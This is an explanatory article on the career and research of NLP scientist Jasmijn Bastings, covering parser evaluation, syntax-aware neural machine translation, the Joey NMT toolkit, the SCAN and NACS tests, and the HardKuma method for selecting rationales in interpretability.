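# Jasmijn Bastings: from Machine Translation in Amsterdam to Interpretability Research at Google DeepMind

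## Who is Jasmijn Bastings, and how did her career run?

Jasmijn Bastings is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. She works in Amsterdam as a Senior Research Scientist at the AI lab Google DeepMind. She started out in machine translation and moved during her PhD towards interpretability, the study of how a trained model arrives at its outputs. In recent years she has turned to gender and language technology.

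On her homepage, Bastings highlights five of her papers from 2017 to 2021. One describes a way to give a translation model information about grammar, and another criticises a popular way of explaining what language models do. She also helped build two free programs: Joey NMT, which beginners use to learn how translation systems work, and the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which developers use to inspect a model's behaviour. On GitHub, where programmers star projects they like, LIT had more than 3,700 stars by June 2026 and Joey NMT had more than 700.

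### Utrecht, Amsterdam, and a paper from outside academia

Bastings took a bachelor's degree in AI at Utrecht University, with a minor in linguistics, and then a master's in AI at the University of Amsterdam, both cum laude. Her homepage gives no years for either degree. She then left academia for a job in industry, decided to do a PhD, and later returned to industry, according to the announcement of her 2021 talk *Academia and Industry...There and back again*.

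A master's project brought Bastings back. In her PhD thesis, *A Tale of Two Sequences* (2020), she recalls living in Sweden when Khalil Sima'an, a computational linguist at the University of Amsterdam, contacted her because he wanted to publish the project. They presented it in May 2014 at LREC, a conference on language resources and evaluation, in Reykjavik.

The project was about parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence and represent it as a tree. In the tree for "IBM makes cars", the sentence splits into a noun phrase ("IBM") and a verb phrase ("makes cars"), and the verb phrase splits into a verb and its object. To grade a parser, researchers compare its trees with trees that human annotators drew for the same sentences. The standard measure, PARSEVAL, counts the individual nodes that match between the two trees. Bastings and Sima'an (2014) objected in *All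 Fragments Count in Parser Evaluation* that two parsers can get nearly the same PARSEVAL score with completely different trees, some far more useful than others.

Their alternative, FREVAL, compares fragments, which are connected pieces of a parse tree of any size. Suppose a parser mislabels only the verb phrase in "IBM makes cars". PARSEVAL deducts one node, while FREVAL also deducts every larger fragment that contains it, including those that join the verb to its subject or object.

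The calculation goes size by size. For each fragment size *s*, FREVAL computes a precision LPₛ, the share of the parser's fragments that also occur in the annotator's tree, and a recall LRₛ, the share of the annotator's fragments that the parser found. It then averages over the sizes:

FLP = Σ αₛ · LPₛ and FLR = Σ αₛ · LRₛ, where the weights αₛ add up to one.

With all the weight on size 1, the result is PARSEVAL. Each fragment size needs its own score because the number of fragments can grow exponentially with the number of nodes, so large fragments would dominate a pooled count.

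Bastings and Sima'an tested nine parser set-ups on section 23 of the Wall Street Journal treebank, a standard test set. Four of them show what happened to the ranking. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number out of 100.

| Parser | Single nodes (PARSEVAL) | Sizes 1–15 | Sizes 1–25 | All sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charniak, with reranking | 91.5 | 58.4 | 40.4 | 18.6 |
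| Berkeley | 90.2 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 15.3 |
| Bansal and Klein, basic | 87.6 | 49.4 | 35.2 | 16.7 |
| Double-DOP | 87.0 | 47.6 | 33.1 | 15.3 |

The Berkeley parser leads the basic Bansal and Klein parser by 2.6 points on single nodes but falls behind when the measure includes larger fragments. Double-DOP starts more than three points behind and catches up. Both parsers that gain ground build their trees from large fragments, so a measure that rewards large fragments was likely to favor them. The last column averages the scores for all 55 sizes, which Bastings and Sima'an weight equally because they have no reason to prefer any. Hardly anything matches beyond size 25, so more than half of the scores in that average are close to zero, which makes the middle columns more informative.

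The paper mattered to Bastings mainly because, as she writes in her thesis, it "proved to me that I could be successful in academia". When she wanted a change, she asked Sima'an about PhD positions. He had one, but the deadline was close. A few months later she moved to Amsterdam.

### The PhD

She did her PhD at the Institute for Logic, Language and Computation (ILLC), a research institute of the University of Amsterdam, with funding from the Dutch research council NWO. Sima'an was her supervisor. Her co-supervisors were Ivan Titov, who was at the University of Edinburgh by the end of the project, and Wilker Aziz, who joined the team after she had started.

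Her subject was changing quickly. For more than a decade, the best translation systems had stored short phrases with their translations and combined them to translate whole sentences. Neural machine translation (NMT) replaced these systems within a few years. An NMT system is a neural network that learns to translate by training on a large collection of sentence pairs in two languages. It produces a translation one word at a time, using the source sentence and the words it has already produced to assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary.

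The encoder-decoder design made this work in 2014. The encoder part of the network turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and the decoder part writes the translation from them. In the first versions, the decoder received a single vector for the whole sentence, however long it was, so a good deal of information was lost.

Attention solved this problem. Before producing each new word, the network scores every position in the source sentence and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The decoder then receives the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. In the thesis, Bastings uses the pair "the white bicycle" and "le vélo blanc" to show how words line up across languages. When the decoder is about to produce "vélo", a well-trained model might put a weight of 0.9 on "bicycle" and divide the remaining 0.1 between "the" and "white". For "blanc", most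 of the weight would shift to "white". Because the weights are easy to read, people soon began to treat them as an explanation of what the model was doing, a practice Bastings later criticized.

Researchers mostly relied on BLEU to tell whether one system translated better than another. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how much a machine translation overlaps with a human reference translation. It combines matches of single words with matches of longer word sequences, much as FREVAL does with fragments of trees. BLEU is quick to compute and repeatable, but a good translation can score badly if its wording differs from the reference.

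The start was slow because Bastings had been away from academia for years and had to brush up her machine learning. Once the project got moving, another research group, which she does not name, published something "extremely similar to what we were trying to do, perhaps even better". Her breakthrough was an NMT model that used the grammatical structure of the source sentence. She presented it in Copenhagen in 2017 at EMNLP, one of the main NLP conferences, and writes that "from then on things started to fall into place."

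During her PhD, she also interned in New York, hosted by Douwe Kiela, Jason Weston, Marco Baroni and Kyunghyun Cho. Her thesis does not name the company, but the resulting paper, *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018), lists all four hosts under Facebook AI Research, with Cho also at New York University, and Bastings under the ILLC. The paper examined a test of whether neural networks can apply what they have learned to new combinations of words. It appeared at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language, where she became a regular participant.

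The workshop takes its name from the common complaint that someone with access to a trained neural network can read every number in it and still have little idea what it has learned. Bastings gives the example of a learned weight of −0.1, whose meaning nobody can tell from the number. Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model has learned, either by analysing a finished model or by designing one whose workings are easier to understand. The first half of her thesis is about linguistic structure in translation, and the second half contains both kinds of interpretability work.

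Her thesis specifies who did what. For the papers on which she was first author, she wrote all the code and ran all the experiments, and her co-authors advised and helped with the writing. For the one paper on which she was second author, a 2018 study with Diego Marcheggiani and Titov, she wrote the code and contributed to the experiments, and the other two did the writing.

Bastings defended the thesis on 8 October 2020. The committee included Lucia Specia of Imperial College London and Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen. Søgaard was first author of a 2021 paper with Bastings on how NLP researchers split their test data.

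### Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind

By the time of the defence she had been at Google for about a year. She joined the company in Berlin in late 2019, according to her speaker biographies on the SCIENCE AI Centre's *AI seminar* page at the University of Copenhagen and in Talks.cam's *Towards Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2022), the notice of a seminar in Cambridge. The exact date is not public, but the affiliations on her papers fit this account. *Joey NMT* (Kreutzer, Bastings and Riezler, 2019) still lists her at the ILLC, while *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) lists her at Google Research in August 2020. By 2021 she was at Google's Amsterdam office.

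In the month of her defence, Bastings published, as first author, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), a position paper that brings together the ideas behind much of her later research. She wrote it with Katja Filippova, a colleague at Google Research who became a frequent co-author. They challenged the habit of reading attention weights as explanations and recommended saliency methods for finding out which words mattered most for a prediction.

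A saliency method, also called input salience or feature attribution, scores each input word by its importance to one prediction. Occlusion is the simplest kind to picture. You run the model on the full sentence, then again with one word blanked out, and the drop in the model's score for its original answer is that word's importance. Other methods compute scores from the model's gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

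Bastings and Filippova want explanations to be faithful, at least when the reader is a developer who wants to understand or repair a model. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. They contrast it with plausibility, the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative might learn to rely on a particular reviewer's name. An explanation that highlights the word "wonderful" would then satisfy most readers but be false, while one that highlights the reviewer's name would look odd but show the developer what to fix.

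Sources differ on which part of Google she belonged to. Her 2020 papers list Google Research, biographies from 2021 list only "Google Amsterdam", and the Cambridge notice of November 2022 places her at Google Brain. These labels are compatible, since Brain was a team within Google Research. On 20 April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced that the Brain team was merging with DeepMind, until then a separate laboratory under the same parent company. She therefore most likely came to Google DeepMind through that merger rather than by changing jobs.

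Bastings's homepage, as of June 2026, lists her as a Senior Research Scientist at Google DeepMind in Amsterdam. A 2024 copy lists the same title but gives her location as "Amsterdam (soon London)". The 2026 copy doesn't mention London.

Her descriptions of her interests have changed more than her job title. Her 2021 biographies listed explainability, fairness and robustness; in late 2022, privacy replaced fairness. Techleap's *Jasmijn Bastings*, a later speaker profile, describes her focus as more inclusive and "gender fair" language technology. On her 2026 homepage, she writes that the principles of feminist AI increasingly guide her work, by which she means building systems that reduce harm and spread the benefits of AI more widely.

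### Workshops and conferences

Bastings has served as a reviewer, area chair and senior area chair for conferences in NLP, where researchers mainly publish their work. People in these roles are volunteers from the field who decide which papers to accept. Reviewers grade the papers, area chairs weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, and senior area chairs oversee a whole subject track.

She was an author at BlackboxNLP in 2018, a reviewer in 2019, and an author again in 2020, with the Filippova paper. She co-organised the workshop in 2021 and 2022. In the preface to the 2021 proceedings, Bastings, Belinkov and colleagues (2021) report that the workshop accepted two papers through ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by the field's conferences, which it worked with for the first time that year.

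She also did similar work at larger conferences. She was an area chair for interpretability at ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, from 2021 to 2023, and won an outstanding area chair award there in 2023. She held the same role at EMNLP from 2021 to 2024, and was senior area chair for ACL's interpretability track in 2024 and 2025.

These roles came to reflect her newer interest after a short delay. In 2024 she helped organise the workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies, and she later sat on the committee for Andrea Piergentili's PhD on gender-inclusive machine translation at the University of Trento. For EMNLP 2026 she was again a senior area chair, this time for the track on ethics, bias and fairness.

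## What did her translation research and teaching tools do?

Many older translation systems worked with parse trees. Neural machine translation (NMT) systems instead read a sentence as a plain string of words. In *Graph Convolutional Encoders for Syntax-aware Neural Machine Translation*, Bastings, Titov and colleagues (2017) asked whether an NMT system would still translate better if it also received the sentence's grammatical structure. Bastings was first author, and the work turned her PhD around.

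In her thesis, Bastings illustrates the problem with two sentences from the linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky. In "birds that fly instinctively swim", the adverb could modify "fly" or "swim". In "instinctively birds that fly swim", it can only modify "swim", even though "fly" is closer. A network given only the string has to learn this from example translations, while a parse tree shows it directly.

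There were reasons to doubt that a tree would help. Recurrent networks, the standard design at the time, process a sentence word by word and learn some grammar on their own, such as subject-verb agreement. In older translation systems, strict grammatical constraints had tended to make the output worse. Bastings therefore supplied the grammar as extra information and let the model learn during training how much of it to use.

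### How the syntactic GCN works

The method starts from a dependency tree, which links each word to its head, the word it depends on. In "The Sherpa climbed the mountain", "Sherpa" and "mountain" depend on "climbed" as its subject and object, and each "the" depends on its noun. An automatic parser, SyntaxNet, produced the trees for all the English source sentences.

The encoder first computes a vector for every word in the usual way. A syntactic graph convolutional network (syntactic GCN) then updates each vector with information from the word's neighbours in the tree. Marcheggiani and Titov had developed this kind of layer for another task, and Bastings and her co-authors brought it to translation. For a word *v*, the new vector is

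h′ᵥ = ReLU( Σ gᵤᵥ · (W_dir · hᵤ + b_label) )

where the sum runs over *v* itself and every word *u* with a direct link to it. ReLU is a standard function that sets negative numbers to zero. The other parts work as follows:

- W_dir is a matrix of learned weights that depends on the direction of the link. There is one matrix for messages from a dependent up to its head, one for messages from a head down to its dependent, and one for a word's message to itself.
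- b_label is a learned vector (a bias) that depends on the grammatical relation, such as subject or object. A separate matrix for every relation would have given the model far too many numbers to learn.
- gᵤᵥ is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the whole message. The layer computes it from the sender's vector and the type of link. Parsers make mistakes, and a gate close to 0 removes a link that looks unreliable.

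For "climbed", the sum has three terms:

h′(climbed) = ReLU( g₁ · (W_self · h(climbed) + b_self) + g₂ · (W_up · h(Sherpa) + b_subject) + g₃ · (W_up · h(mountain) + b_object) )

After one layer, the vector for "climbed" contains information about who climbed and what they climbed, but nothing from either "the", because neither links directly to the verb. A second layer repeats the calculation on the updated vectors, with its own weights. The first layer has already added information from each article to the vectors for "Sherpa" and "mountain", so "climbed" now receives information from all five words. "Sherpa" also receives information from "mountain" through the verb. In general, *k* layers carry information across *k* links of the tree, however many words lie between the two ends in the sentence.

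Bastings first tested the mechanism on an artificial task. She shuffled random strings of three to ten letters and linked each letter to the one that had originally preceded it. She also linked each letter to an arbitrary position, using a separate set of labels for these fake links. The model had to restore the original order, which it could only do by following the real links. After six passes through 25,000 training examples, it reached a BLEU score of 99.2 on new strings, and the gate values it learned for real and fake labels were far apart. The labels in this task were perfectly reliable, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the gates work when a real parser makes mistakes.

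### What grammar added to the translations

Bastings tested the GCN on top of three encoders, using the same decoder each time. The bag-of-words encoder represents each word and its position, without context. The convolutional encoder uses a window of five words, and the recurrent encoder covers the whole sentence in both directions. She also gave the versions without grammar an extra layer, in which each word receives only its own vector, so that any gain would come from the syntax tree rather than a deeper network.

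The BLEU scores below come from the thesis. The small training sets contain about 227,000 sentence pairs for English–German and 181,000 for English–Czech.

| Encoder and training data | Without grammar | With syntactic GCN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, bag of words | 9.5 | 12.2 | 2.7 |
| English–German, convolutional | 12.6 | 13.7 | 1.1 |
| English–German, recurrent | 14.9 | 16.1 | 1.2 |
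| English–Czech, bag of words | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| English–Czech, convolutional | 8.1 | 8.7 | 0.6 |
| English–Czech, recurrent | 8.9 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
| English–German, recurrent, 4.5 million pairs | 23.3 | 23.9 | 0.6 |

The bag-of-words encoder gained the most, as expected, since it had no other source of context. The recurrent encoder gained slightly more than the convolutional one, even though it already had access to the whole sentence. Separate measures of word choice and word order also improved.

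The gain for English–German halved with twenty times as much data. The scores in the last row are much higher partly because both systems in that row used a better search for the most probable translation. The thesis gives one score per system and doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the consistent direction across all seven comparisons is better evidence than the 0.6-point gain on the large data set.

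Bastings expected the tree to help most with long sentences, where related words can be far apart, but the gain was about the same for short and long ones. She suggests that the parser makes more mistakes on long sentences, which would cancel the advantage. On the English–German validation data, one GCN layer left BLEU at 14.1, a second raised it to 14.8, and a third brought no further improvement.

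### Semantic roles and learned graphs

A GCN can work with any graph over the words, so the next step was to try graphs of meaning as well as grammar. The 2018 study with Marcheggiani and Titov used a graph of semantic roles, which record who did what to whom. In "Yesterday, HAL was bought by IBM for $1", IBM is the buyer, HAL is the thing bought and $1 is the price. The roles stay the same in "IBM bought HAL for $1 yesterday", although the subject and object change.

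These are the English–German scores for the recurrent encoder:

| Information added | 227,000 pairs | 4.5 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 23.3 |
| Syntax | 16.1 | 23.9 |
| Semantic roles | 15.6 | 24.5 |
| Syntax and semantic roles | 15.8 | 24.9 |

On the small data set, syntax alone worked best. On the large one, semantic roles helped twice as much as syntax, and combining the two beat the plain system by 1.6 points. Bastings tentatively suggests that a recurrent network learns more syntax by itself as the data grows, while semantic roles still provide new information. If that is right, some kinds of linguistic structure can stay useful with more data even as the gain from syntax shrinks.

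Both kinds of graph require a parser. In a later chapter of her thesis, Bastings tried to do without one by having the model produce its own graph while it learned to translate. One part of the model scores every other word in the sentence as a possible head for each word:

score(i, k) = (qᵢ · kₖ) / √d

Here qᵢ is a vector for the word that needs a head, kₖ is a vector for the candidate, and d is their dimension. The model adds random noise to the scores and converts them into weights that sum to one, usually with most of the weight on a few candidates. A GCN in the translation part uses these weights as links in a graph. The two parts share no parameters and only the graph passes between them, so any improvement has to come from the graph.

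For English–Japanese, the learned graph raised BLEU from 18.1 to 24.3 with plain word vectors and from 24.6 to 26.7 with a convolutional encoder. With an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, the score rose only from 28.7 to 29.1. In the three other directions the LSTM gained nothing, and for German–English it lost 0.4 points. The graphs had become largely trivial. In the English–Japanese LSTM model, each word put practically all its weight on a single head, which was on average two positions away, compared with nearly seven for the convolutional encoder.

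This seems to conflict with the 2017 result, where a recurrent encoder improved when given a parse tree. The reason is probably that a parser is trained on hand-annotated sentences, so its trees add information from outside the translation data. A learned graph can only contain information from the translation data, which an LSTM can learn without a graph.

### Is explicit grammar still useful?

In 2020, Bastings acknowledged that syntax helps less as the amount of training data grows. She cited a 2019 study by Anna Currey and Kenneth Heafield, who found the same pattern with the Transformer, the architecture that was replacing recurrent networks. Parse trees gave their system modest gains with little training data and none with more. But Bastings argued that it was still worthwhile to give networks linguistic information, because most languages don't have data sets as large as those for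 English.

One weakness of this reply is that many of those languages also lack a good parser. But her method parses only the source sentence, so it could still help translate from English into a language with few resources. Her English–Czech experiment was such a case. It used a small data set and an English parser, and the recurrent system gained 0.7 points.

The Transformer also made the GCN less distinctive. In a Transformer, every word collects information from every other word, with weights that the model computes for each sentence. Bastings points out in the thesis abstract that this amounts to graph convolution over a dense graph, where every word is linked to every other. The model can build whatever links it needs, with several sets of them in each layer. By 2020 researchers had also recovered grammatical distances between words from the vectors of BERT, a Transformer trained on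 plain text. Such a model has evidently learned some grammar without a parser, though Bastings considered it an open question how systematic that knowledge is.

Work on explicit grammar continued for some years. In *Neural Machine Translation with Dynamic Graph Convolutional Decoder*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the output side, with a system that produces a translation and its syntactic graph together. It beat both ordinary systems and other syntax-aware ones on five benchmarks.

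Today's large language models are also Transformers, and they translate from raw text without a parse tree. That fits the trend in Bastings's results, since these models learn from far more text than her systems did. Translation systems no longer normally use explicit grammar, but her 2017 finding still holds for the case she tested, a recurrent network trained on a modest amount of data.

### *The Annotated Encoder-Decoder*

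While she was working on these models, Bastings also wrote *The Annotated Encoder-Decoder with Attention*, a tutorial on building a complete recurrent NMT system in PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. The page has no date, but the Joey NMT paper cites it as a 2018 work. She describes it as a "prequel" to *The Annotated Transformer*, a similar tutorial by Alexander Rush. It alternates explanation with working code, which readers can run in their browser.

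The tutorial starts with the encoder, which processes the sentence once from left to right and once from right to left, so that each word's vector reflects what comes before and after it. It then covers the decoder and the attention mechanism, with the formulas next to the code that implements them. Bastings also covers practical matters that research papers tend to skip, such as how to process sentences of different lengths at the same time. She explains that during training, the decoder receives the correct previous word at each step, even if it would have predicted another.

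The first exercise is to copy a string of nine numbers. After one pass through the training data, the model outputs only eights for one of the two test strings. After ten passes, it copies both correctly. The second is real translation from German to English, with about 143,000 short sentence pairs.

The tutorial prints sample translations after every training pass. One German sentence begins "er sah sehr glücklich aus", meaning "he looked very happy". The verb is split, so "sah" alone means "saw", and only the "aus" at the end changes the meaning to "looked". The model writes "he saw very happy" after two passes, "he looked very happy" after three, and "he saw very happy" again after four, although its average error on the validation data fell throughout. A beginner can see from this that a better overall score doesn't guarantee a better translation of every sentence.

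### Joey NMT

Joey NMT was meant both for learning and as a starting point for research. A tutorial is good for learning, but its simple model doesn't translate well enough to build research on. Julia Kreutzer was first author of the 2019 paper, Bastings second and Stefan Riezler of Heidelberg University third. They intended Joey NMT for students who need an NMT system for a seminar project, a thesis or an internship.

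Kreutzer, Bastings and Riezler wanted Joey NMT to achieve 80% of the translation quality of a common toolkit with 20% of the code. They came close to the size target, with 2,250 lines of code in 20 files, compared with 10,287 lines in 94 files for OpenNMT-py and 11,628 lines in 82 files for XNMT. In the paper's text, they put the difference at nine to ten times, but these counts give about five. Joey NMT also had almost twice as many comments per line of code as the other two.

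Joey NMT's quality was far above 80%. On a standard English–German test, its Transformer scored 27.4 BLEU, the same as the Marian toolkit and 0.1 below Sockeye, the best system in the comparison. On Latvian–English it scored 18.0, again 0.1 below Sockeye. The scores for the other toolkits came from a 2018 study, so some of those toolkits may have improved in the meantime.

Bastings and her co-authors also tested whether beginners could understand Joey NMT's code, which they believed nobody had done for an NMT toolkit before. Eight undergraduates took a 20-hour crash course on NMT and PyTorch, worked through the Joey NMT tutorial on their own and then answered 31 questions about the program. Some were about using it, and others were about which lines to change to get a different result. Six graduate students who already worked on NMT answered the same questions.

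The novices had never built a translation system, but they still got 66% of the points, in an average of 118 minutes. The experts got 82% in 77 minutes. Both differences were statistically significant, so the abstract's claim that novices did "almost as well as experts" is too strong. The study doesn't show that Joey NMT is easier to understand than other toolkits, because nobody took a similar quiz on the others.

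Joey NMT is probably best known for its use in translating African languages. Its developers released ready-trained models for translating English into five languages of South Africa, including Zulu and Afrikaans. Masakhane, a community that grew out of a 2019 deep learning school in Africa, then adopted the toolkit. According to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, Masakhane offers a starter notebook for training Joey NMT on a new language, and its members have built models for various African languages. Another team put these models on a public translation website. Others have adapted Joey NMT for sign language, Egyptian hieroglyphs and translation between Cantonese and Mandarin.

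Bastings no longer maintains the program. On the 2024 copy of her homepage, she names Mayumi Ohta as the maintainer, and Ohta has also extended the program to speech translation. When Ecosyste.ms updated its entry in January 2025, nobody had changed the code for almost a year. The developers tested the release on the Python package index, version 2.3.0, with a 2023 version of PyTorch. The maintainers turn down most new features to keep the code short enough for a beginner to read.

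## How did she turn to interpretability during the PhD?

Bastings began working on interpretability about a year before she joined Google. The two projects in the second half of her thesis date from September 2018 and May 2019, and both papers give her University of Amsterdam address. One project examined what existing encoder-decoder networks had learned, and the other built a text classifier that shows which words it used.

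### SCAN and NACS

The 2018 internship paper dealt with a test called SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had recently created. A person who learns a made-up verb, "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice". SCAN tests whether encoder-decoder networks can do the same, with 20,910 artificial commands that they have to convert into actions:

- "jump" becomes JUMP.
- "jump thrice and turn left twice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP LTURN LTURN.
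- "jump opposite left after walk twice" becomes WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

Bastings and colleagues suspected that a network could do well without learning how commands combine. Only "after" reorders whole phrases, at most once per command. Otherwise the network can translate the command piece by piece from left to right and count the repetitions. It doesn't need to keep track of which actions it has already produced, whereas in real translation the next word depends heavily on the previous ones.

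To test this, they removed the connection that feeds the decoder's previous output word back into it, but kept the attention mechanism and the decoder's internal state. If they were right, the network would still pass SCAN without that connection.

They then reversed the task and called it NACS. The network receives the actions and must produce a command, and any command that leads to those actions counts as correct. For example, four left turns can be written as "turn around left" or as "turn opposite left" twice. The network now has to take its own output into account, because the right continuation after the first phrase depends on whether it has just written "around" or "opposite".

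The table shows the percentage of completely correct answers, averaged over three runs, for a network with attention and GRUs, a common type of recurrent unit.

| Test | SCAN, intact | SCAN, link cut | NACS, intact | NACS, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split ("simple") | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 51.2 |
| Longer sequences than in training | 18.1 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 2.0 |
| New commands with "turn left" | 59.1 | 90.8 | 55.9 | 16.9 |
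| New commands with "jump" | 12.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the random split, the damaged network still scored perfectly on SCAN but failed about half of NACS. A perfect SCAN score therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to combine commands in a way that would work elsewhere.

For the "turn left" test, the training data contained that command only on its own. Cutting the link raised the SCAN score by more than 30 points, which fits the idea that SCAN favours simple decoders. But with LSTM units, the same cut lowered the score from 83.8% to 57.6%, according to an appendix to Bastings's thesis. Scores on this test also varied a lot between runs.

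The networks did very poorly on the "jump" test, perhaps because nothing in the training data indicated that "jump" was a verb. After the researchers added 32 longer commands with "jump", the intact GRU network reached 99.6% on SCAN but only 42.0% on NACS.

They also cut the link in a small English–French translation system, and BLEU fell from 32.1 to 30.2. This supports NACS as the more realistic test, although the drop was much smaller than on NACS, partly because BLEU counts partial matches.

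*Learning Symbolic Rules for Reasoning in Quasi-Natural Language* (2021) later described a system that solved SCAN by learning 20 explicit rules, which correspond to the ones behind the data set. In her thesis, Bastings pointed out that newer benchmarks shared one of SCAN's weaknesses: their inputs were never ambiguous, whereas real language often is.

### A classifier that selects its own evidence

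The 2019 project started from a design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) that uses two neural networks. The first, a selector, reads the whole text and picks out a rationale, a short part of the text that is enough for the prediction. The second, a classifier, receives only those words. If the task is to predict how many stars a reviewer gave a beer for its look, the selector might pick "a dark amber color with decent head" and drop the sentences about smell and taste. Nobody marks the right words during training, so the selector has to learn from the classifier's errors and a penalty for selecting too much text.

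The selector is hard to train because each word is either in or out. Neural networks learn by using gradients to change each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. But if the selector raises a word's chance of selection from 60% to 61%, most random draws stay the same, and in a few the word jumps from out to in, so there is no gradient to follow through the draw. Trying every possible selection is also impractical, because a sentence of 20 words has more than a million.

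Lei and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method that tries out random selections and makes the successful ones more likely. It doesn't need a slope, but its estimates can be very noisy. In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019), Bastings, Aziz and Titov replaced the yes-or-no choice with a number that is often exactly 0 or 1 but can fall in between. The classifier receives each word's vector multiplied by that number, so 0 removes the word completely.

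### The HardKuma distribution

The number comes from a distribution that Bastings and her co-authors named HardKuma, short for Hard Kumaraswamy. They adapted a stretch-and-clip technique that Christos Louizos, Max Welling and Diederik Kingma had developed to remove unnecessary parameters from neural networks. A draw takes three steps:

1. Draw a number *k* from a Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1 but never gives exactly 0 or 1. Two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape. In practice, the computer draws *u* uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
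2. Stretch the range so that it runs from *l*, just below 0, to *r*, just above 1: t = l + (r − l) · k.
3. Clip the result: h = min(1, max(0, t)). Everything below 0 becomes 0, and everything above 1 becomes 1.

With a = b = 0.5 and a range from −0.1 to 1.1, the first formula becomes k = (1 − (1 − u)²)² and the second t = −0.1 + 1.2k. Three draws then look like this:

| Uniform draw *u* | *k* | Stretched value *t* | Final value *h* |
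|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

The chance of an exact 0 is the chance that *k* falls below 0.1/1.2, and the chance of an exact 1 is the chance that it falls above 1.1/1.2. The Kumaraswamy distribution has a simple formula for the probability of a value below *k*, namely F(k) = 1 − (1 − kᵃ)ᵇ. In this example:

P(h = 0) = F(0.083) ≈ 0.16 and P(h = 1) = 1 − F(0.917) ≈ 0.21

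The remaining 63% of draws fall between 0 and 1. The selector produces a separate *a* and *b* for each word, so it can make 0 almost certain for one word and 1 almost certain for the next.

Gradients can now pass through the selection because all the randomness is in *u*, which doesn't depend on the network. For a given *u*, a small change in *a* or *b* produces a small change in *h*, unless clipping has fixed *h* at 0 or 1.

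The same formulas make it possible to set the amount of text in advance. A word's chance of selection is 1 − P(h = 0), and the sum of these chances is the expected length of the rationale. If every word in a 100-word review had the shape in the example, the selector would keep about 84 words. To get down to 13, it has to learn shapes that make 0 much more likely for most words. Training adds this term to the error:

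λ · (expected share of selected text − target share)

During training, the weight λ rises when the model selects too much text and falls when it selects too little. A second term of the same kind limits how often the selection switches on and off, which favours whole phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues had fixed their penalty weights beforehand, so they could control the length only indirectly. When Bastings applied the same control to their model, training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word.

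### Beer reviews and film reviews

Bastings repeated the main experiment from 2016, on 220,000 beer reviews with separate ratings for different aspects of the beer. In a smaller test set, annotators had marked which sentences were about which aspect. Precision is the percentage of selected words that fall inside the marked sentences. The models selected about 13% of the text for look and 7% for smell and taste.

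| Method | Look | Smell | Taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the highest attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Lei and colleagues, original result | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Lei and colleagues, reimplemented by Bastings | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

HardKuma did best on all three aspects, with the largest gain on taste, which the 2019 paper calls palate. Attention weights came last.

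High precision is easier to reach on this data than it may seem. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), Yu and colleagues point out that a single sentence often covers each aspect, so a selector can find it by topic. The result shows that HardKuma found the right part of the review, but it reveals much less about how the classifier used that part.

In the second experiment, the models sorted sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. With about 40% of the text, HardKuma classified 45.8% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 42.2% for the earlier method and 47.4% for a model with the full text. The paper describes this result as matching the full-text model, which is true on the validation data, but HardKuma was 1.6 points behind on the test data.

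The choice of words looked sensible. At a stricter setting, where it kept 24% of the text, HardKuma selected 119 of the 146 words that annotators had rated very negative, but only 3,378 of the 18,231 neutral ones.

Bastings and colleagues also used HardKuma in the attention mechanism of a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. More than 90% of the attention weights became exactly 0, and accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 85.5%.

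### Does the rationale show how the model decided?

The beer experiment measured agreement with people, not faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also warned against trusting a model just because its designers call it inherently interpretable. Bastings accepted the point about evaluation. She cites them at the end of her thesis and writes that comparison with human annotations "might not be adequate" for uncovering a model's true reasoning.

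A more specific problem is that the selector can work out the answer itself and encode it in its choice of words. Yu and colleagues called this degeneration. In their example, the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The classifier can then get every answer right from the word's position alone, and the rationale explains nothing. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that when the input fully determines the label, selecting at most one feature can be enough to encode it.

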